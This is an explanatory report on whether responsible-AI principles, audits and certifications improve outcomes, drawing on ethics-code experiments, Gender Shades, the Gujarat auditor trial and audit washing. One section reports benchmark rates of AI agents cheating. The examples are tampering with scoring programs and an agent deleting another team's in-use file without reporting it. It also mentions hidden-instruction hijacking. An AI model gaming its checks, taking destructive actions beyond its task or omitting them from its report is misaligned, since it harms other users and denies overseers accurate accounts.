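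Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in 2023 that it would pause the development of more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough by the standards it had set. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It kept some commitments of its own, including regular public reports on risk, and separately set out what it thinks the whole industry should do.

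Critics reply that a promise to pause has value only when pausing would set the company back, and that Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise. Anyone who trusted the company because of that promise got less than they expected. Anthropic may still be right about what happens if one company stops alone. But that would be a reason for rules that bind every developer, because the same competitive pressure would weaken any company's voluntary pledge.

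Neither company hid the change, so it would be hard to call the new policies deceptive. But consumer law sets some limits on rewriting promises. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected. A company can usually make weaker promises to future customers, but it might not be allowed to apply them to people who relied on the old ones.

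Auditors and buyers can take simple steps to protect themselves against later changes to a standard or policy. The audit report should name the dated version of the standard, and the auditor should keep a copy. A retailer buying an AI product can attach to the contract the supplier's responsible-AI policy as it stood on the day of signing. If the supplier later deletes a promise from its website, it still owes the retailer that promise until the contract ends.

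### From voluntary standards to binding rules

Defenders of voluntary standards argue that such standards can lead to enforceable ones. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, cites social-media companies, which set up user complaint procedures before most countries required them. The EU's Digital Services Act and Indian rules from 2021 later made such procedures compulsory. Gupta also points to model cards, which the EU AI Act mentions, and to the testing practices in a 2023 White House order on AI.

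Those last two examples are weaker than the first. The Act mentions model cards in its preamble, which imposes no duty by itself, and President Trump revoked the White House order in January 2025. Legislators might also have written much the same rules without the industry's example. Gupta acknowledges that companies sometimes adopt voluntary measures to avoid regulation they would like less, and that they apply them inconsistently. Meta, for instance, disclosed the training data for its first Llama model but not for the second. Gupta concludes that AI needs legally binding standards.

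The argument is strong for contracts. Microsoft had already decided what to require of its own teams, so it could copy parts of that standard into its requirements for suppliers. But it later deleted two of those requirements, so a contract can have the same weakness as the standard it is based on.

The clearest legal example is in California, where several AI developers had voluntarily published policies on how they would handle severe risks from their models. A state law known as SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish such a policy and follow it, and bans materially false statements about whether they do. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers set their own standards, however, and can weaken them if they publish the new policy and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause,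 but it would have to explain why publicly, and the state could hold it to the promise until it did.

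## Whether standards and audits improve outcomes

A law like California's can hold a company to its own policy, but a company can follow its policy and still sell a bad product. Critics of responsible-AI standards say this is what usually happens. Their claim is easier to test as three separate questions: whether principles change what developers do, whether audits change products, and whether certified organisations cause less harm. There is some evidence on each, although much of it is old or comes from other industries.

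### Principles and developers' decisions

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading a code of ethics changes developers' decisions. They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. The researchers asked 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest learned that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, many adapted from dilemmas that developers had described online.

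The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. In one situation, a developer could finish some work either by copying data to a personal drive and taking it home or by staying late at the office. With or without the code, 84% of the professionals chose to stay late.

The experiment by McNamara and colleagues is limited evidence against codes of ethics. With 49 professionals who saw the code and 56 who didn't, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, and could easily miss a smaller one. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a general statement. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do under deadline pressure. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other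 fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two that found no effect.

Teaching principles through real cases of what went wrong might work better. Another situation involved writing software that cheats an official test, as Volkswagen's engineers did with diesel emissions. None of the 19 students who mentioned that scandal afterwards was willing to write the software, while students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. The students weren't randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. Still, a company could try this kind of teaching at little expense.

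The experiment tested only the effect of reading a code, not of following a standard like Microsoft's from 2022, which requires a team to set pass marks, record its results and get an impact assessment approved. A buyer should give a supplier little credit for having principles, and should ask which product decisions those principles have changed.

### After an audit names the companies

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that classifies people in photographs as male or female. They named the companies whose products they tested (IBM, Microsoft and Face++) and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

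All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The two companies that had not been named, Amazon and Kairos, did much worse than those three. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of the darker-skinned women in the test and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, although their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%.

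These results are some of the best evidence that an AI audit can change a product. The changes were large and quick, and came where the audit had found the worst results. But the audit was not an experiment. The researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those two companies might also have been improving from a worse starting point. A company that expects a second test on the same photographs may also improve more on those faces than on others. The improvement was also limited to one narrow task. NIST reported in 2019 that similar concerns about bias applied to facial recognition, which is used to identify people.

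In March 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues published a test of speech recognition software from five large companies. On average, the software got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft says the study showed that its pre-release tests had not covered enough of the ways people speak. It hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied recordings. Its account gives no later error rates, so it is unclear how much the gap narrowed. The retailer wants its telephone chatbot to understand every caller, so it would need a new test of the current software.

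In both audits, outside researchers measured a specific error, named the products and published the numbers. They didn't need a principle-based standard to do this, so their success is evidence for auditing products, not for standards. Outside research may even have influenced a standard. Microsoft says its 2022 standard records the steps it took to improve its speech software, so the fairness goal that requires teams to look for groups at risk was partly a response to a fault that outsiders had found.

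Publicity is also a limited remedy. It works on companies whose customers read the news and can switch to a competitor, and it depends on researchers being able to buy or borrow the product. Nobody outside a bank can test its loan tool on invented applicants without the bank's help. New York City tried to require similar publicity by law, but most of the employers that researchers checked had published nothing.

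### Whether certified organisations cause less harm

No published study seems to compare the harm done by products from companies with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard is only three years old. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for a new kind of certificate, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and other schemes, and found that none of them requires evidence that a system benefits the communities it serves.

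The existing research relies on what companies report. The AI Standards Hub describes BSI's interviews with 16 people, including compliance officers and engineers, at organisations that had adopted the standard early. Such interviews can show why companies want the certificate and what they find difficult, but they can't show that the products improved. People who have just spent months on a certificate have reason to think it was worthwhile, and BSI sells certification.

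Older management-system standards offer better data. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial facilities. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their polluting emissions more than the others, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and legal compliance. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, half of them certified to the quality standard ISO 9001. The certified companies survived more often and grew faster. They were also more likely to report no injuries that qualified for compensation, but the researchers found no evidence that the total cost of injuries changed.

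None of these studies assigns certification at random, so its effect is hard to isolate. A well-run factory may find it easier to get a certificate and may also pollute less either way. Researchers can correct for differences they can measure, but not for unmeasured ones such as how much a manager cares.

These results give a little reason to hope that ISO/IEC 42001 does good. American factories have to report many of their emissions in a standard form, so their managers know which number to reduce and researchers can check whether they did. AI companies have no equivalent figure for wrong refunds or unfair rejections. ISO 14001 also works alongside laws that limit pollution, but the EU's rules for high-risk AI have not yet taken effect. A supplier can also replace the model behind a certified AI service overnight, while a factory's main emissions change slowly.

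A large buyer could test whether certification improves products by offering to pay for it at a randomly chosen half of its small AI suppliers, then testing every supplier's product a year later. If 30% of the products from uncertified suppliers failed and certification reduced that to 20%, the buyer would need about 290 suppliers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies buy from that many AI suppliers, but a company of Microsoft's size or a national government might.

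### Changing who pays the auditor

The clearest evidence on audit design comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute must have an audit every year, and each plant had always chosen and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants kept the usual system and the rest got a new one.

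| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | About 24,000 rupees on average, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central fund |
| Checks on the auditor | None | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay, in the second year |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

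Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. Nearly three-quarters of the reported readings were just below the limit, but only 19% of plants were actually in that range. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors who charged 24,000 had probably not taken all the readings.

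Some auditors audited plants in both groups, and they reported more accurately for plants under the new system than for those under the old one, so the new system did not work by bringing in more honest people.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to a summary of the research. The fall was larger for water pollutants (0.30) than for air pollutants (0.05). It was concentrated among the plants with the highest readings, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the plants, at least temporarily. Gujarat adopted the reform in January 2015.

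Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, they can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. They have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the extra pay for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries. The new system still had faults, since reported readings continued to cluster a little below the limit.

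AI auditors have the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues list several markets in which the company under audit hires the auditor, including ISO 14001 certification, and the same is true of ISO/IEC 42001 certification and New York's bias audits. The trial also depended on two conditions that are harder to find in AI auditing. First, two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two AI auditors may design different tests unless somebody has fixed the criteria. Second, the plants had a reason to care about an accurate report because a regulator read it and could act, whereas a bad result alone brings no penalty under New York's law.

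Repeating a sample of the work is the easiest part to copy. If an auditor invents 15 readings and each has a 20% chance of a second check, there is about a 96% chance that someone will check at least one. Microsoft could assign assessors to its suppliers instead of letting suppliers choose, and have a second assessor redo a fifth of the tests. A retailer with one supplier has no pool of auditors to assign, but it can have someone else re-mark 100 of the chatbot's 500 answers without telling the first auditor which ones.

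### Two models under one company's principles

A company's products can behave very differently even though the same principles apply to all of them. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest in the test.

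Cheating here means taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the program that scores it. In one example, an agent had to free space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan ran each scenario several times, but the results are still uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Uncertainty of that size can't explain the 55-point gap between two Google models. Google's principles cover both models, so a customer who reads them learns almost nothing about how often either model will cheat.

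The comparison doesn't show that the principles had no effect. Nobody has built a version of Gemini without them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash might have cheated even more in their absence. The models also belong to different generations, so the gap may mostly reflect progress in training. Google's principles set no maximum acceptable rate of cheating, so an auditor couldn't record 62.8% as a breach. Cheating also isn't the only thing that matters. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on a test of whether outsiders can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads.

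The 8.0% figure is an average across 25 scenarios, so a buyer also can't assume that 8% of its own tasks will go wrong. A model could get the same figure by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the others. If one of those two resembled the buyer's work, the true risk would be far higher than 8%. Gray Swan funds the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

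If the retailer's supplier moved the refund agent to a cheaper model from the same developer, the agent might behave differently even though the developer's principles and the supplier's certificate would stay the same.

### Audit washing

A company engages in audit washing when it uses a weak audit to make a product look responsible. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making misleading claims about the environment. A company can do this without any false statements in the audit, by limiting the scope to its safest product, supplying easy test cases, or commissioning three audits and publishing the most favorable one. Buyers who see the audit may then stop asking questions about the product.

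*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, examines how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors can seldom judge the work itself because they can't watch every operation or sit through every lecture. Instead, they check whether the organisation's own system of control has targets, records and reviews. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to examine. The audit then reassures outsiders on the basis of the records rather than the work. If a scandal still occurs, people usually call for more auditing.

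Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. In some organisations, staff fill in the forms and the auditor approves them, but the work doesn't change. In others, the audit distorts the work because staff put their effort into whatever the auditor counts. A chatbot team might write an excellent impact assessment that no engineer opens, or spend time documenting its reviews of complaints that it could have spent reading them.

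Much of the material that AI auditors use concerns process rather than outcomes. ISO/IEC 42001 consists of process criteria, and the Dutch Court of Audit assessed nine algorithms without measuring how often they were wrong. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) uses the term "governance theatre" for a situation in which the number of policy documents grows without any increase in enforcement.

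Gujarat's old system shows that audits can continue every year even when all sides think they work badly. Before the trial, plants and auditors told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, well under half the cost of doing the work. The regulator believed the reports were inaccurate, so it gave most of them only a formal review. The plants went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but they lost.

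But the same trial is also the best evidence against Power's pessimism. The new system kept the same auditors, plants and legal limits, yet within two years it produced more truthful reports and cleaner water, which shows that audits need not be empty. Power's criticism also does not apply to Gender Shades, because its researchers measured what the products did instead of reviewing the companies' records.

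Neither case fully answers Power's concern about what happens when the important thing is hard to count, because pollution and classification errors are easy to count. If an auditor can count how many recommendations a loan officer overturns but can't measure whether a rejected applicant got a proper hearing, the bank will tend to improve the overturn figures and neglect the hearings.

A buyer who suspects audit washing can ask the supplier what it changed in the product after its last audit. A useful answer would list the faults, with an error rate before and after each repair. If the supplier can show only a new policy and a training course, the audit probably had little effect on customers. If the audit found nothing to change, the buyer should check whether the tests were hard enough to find a fault.

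### Faults that nobody thought to test for

Defenders of process criteria reply that a complaints log or a review of intended uses can catch faults that no outcome test was designed to find. Two of Microsoft's decisions illustrate this. Its Custom Neural Voice service creates artificial voices that sound almost exactly like real speakers. The most convincing voice gets the best score on a quality test, but it is also the most useful for fraud. Microsoft says that its review of sensitive uses led it to restrict who could buy the service, define acceptable uses, and add technical checks that the speaker was taking part. In 2022 it also announced that it would retire the features of its face-analysis service that guessed people's emotions, gender and age. One reason was that experts don't agree on what "emotions" means. Software can very accurately match the labels that people have given to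 photographs and still be wrong about how a smiling customer feels.

The second decision affected one of the features that Gender Shades had tested. After that audit, Microsoft's software got better at guessing whether a face was a man's or a woman's. Reviewing the feature's purpose could lead Microsoft to ask whether to sell it at all, which measuring its accuracy could not. However, these are Microsoft's own accounts, and the company gives no figures on fraud or other harm before and after the decisions. It might have made the same decisions without a written standard, for instance to avoid bad publicity.

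The argument is stronger for rare faults. Suppose the retailer's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month and gives seriously harmful advice in one of every 10,000, on a subject nobody anticipated. If a quarter of those customers complain, and someone reads every complaint, the retailer has about a 95% chance of learning of the fault within a year. Testing would need about 30,000 conversations to give the same chance, and they would have to include the right subject. However, if the retailer relied on complaints, about a dozen customers would receive the harmful advice in that year.

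It is much less certain whether companies' own monitoring finds faults in practice. Mumtaz and colleagues analysed 480 AI system failures from a public database, covering 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring had discovered only 24, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had revealed the rest. The system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5% of cases, but typically after it had done harm and under outside pressure.

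The 5% probably understates what monitoring achieves, because a fault that a company finds and fixes quietly never enters such a database. But the study doesn't show that monitoring reduces harm. The researchers searched news reports and database entries for evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act will require. They found at least some in 87.5% of the failures that companies discovered themselves, compared with 5.3% of the others. However, they counted how a failure came to light as part of that evidence, so a company that discovered its own fault was almost bound to score well.

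An auditor can get better evidence from a single company by testing its processes. For each serious fault of the past year, the auditor records who noticed it first, how long it had been affecting people, and how long the repair took. The auditor can also plant a few harmless faults in a test copy, as with the false recommendations in the bank's queue, and see how many the staff report. If customers or journalists were the first to notice 19 of the last 20 serious faults, the company's monitoring isn't working, even if its documents meet every process criterion.
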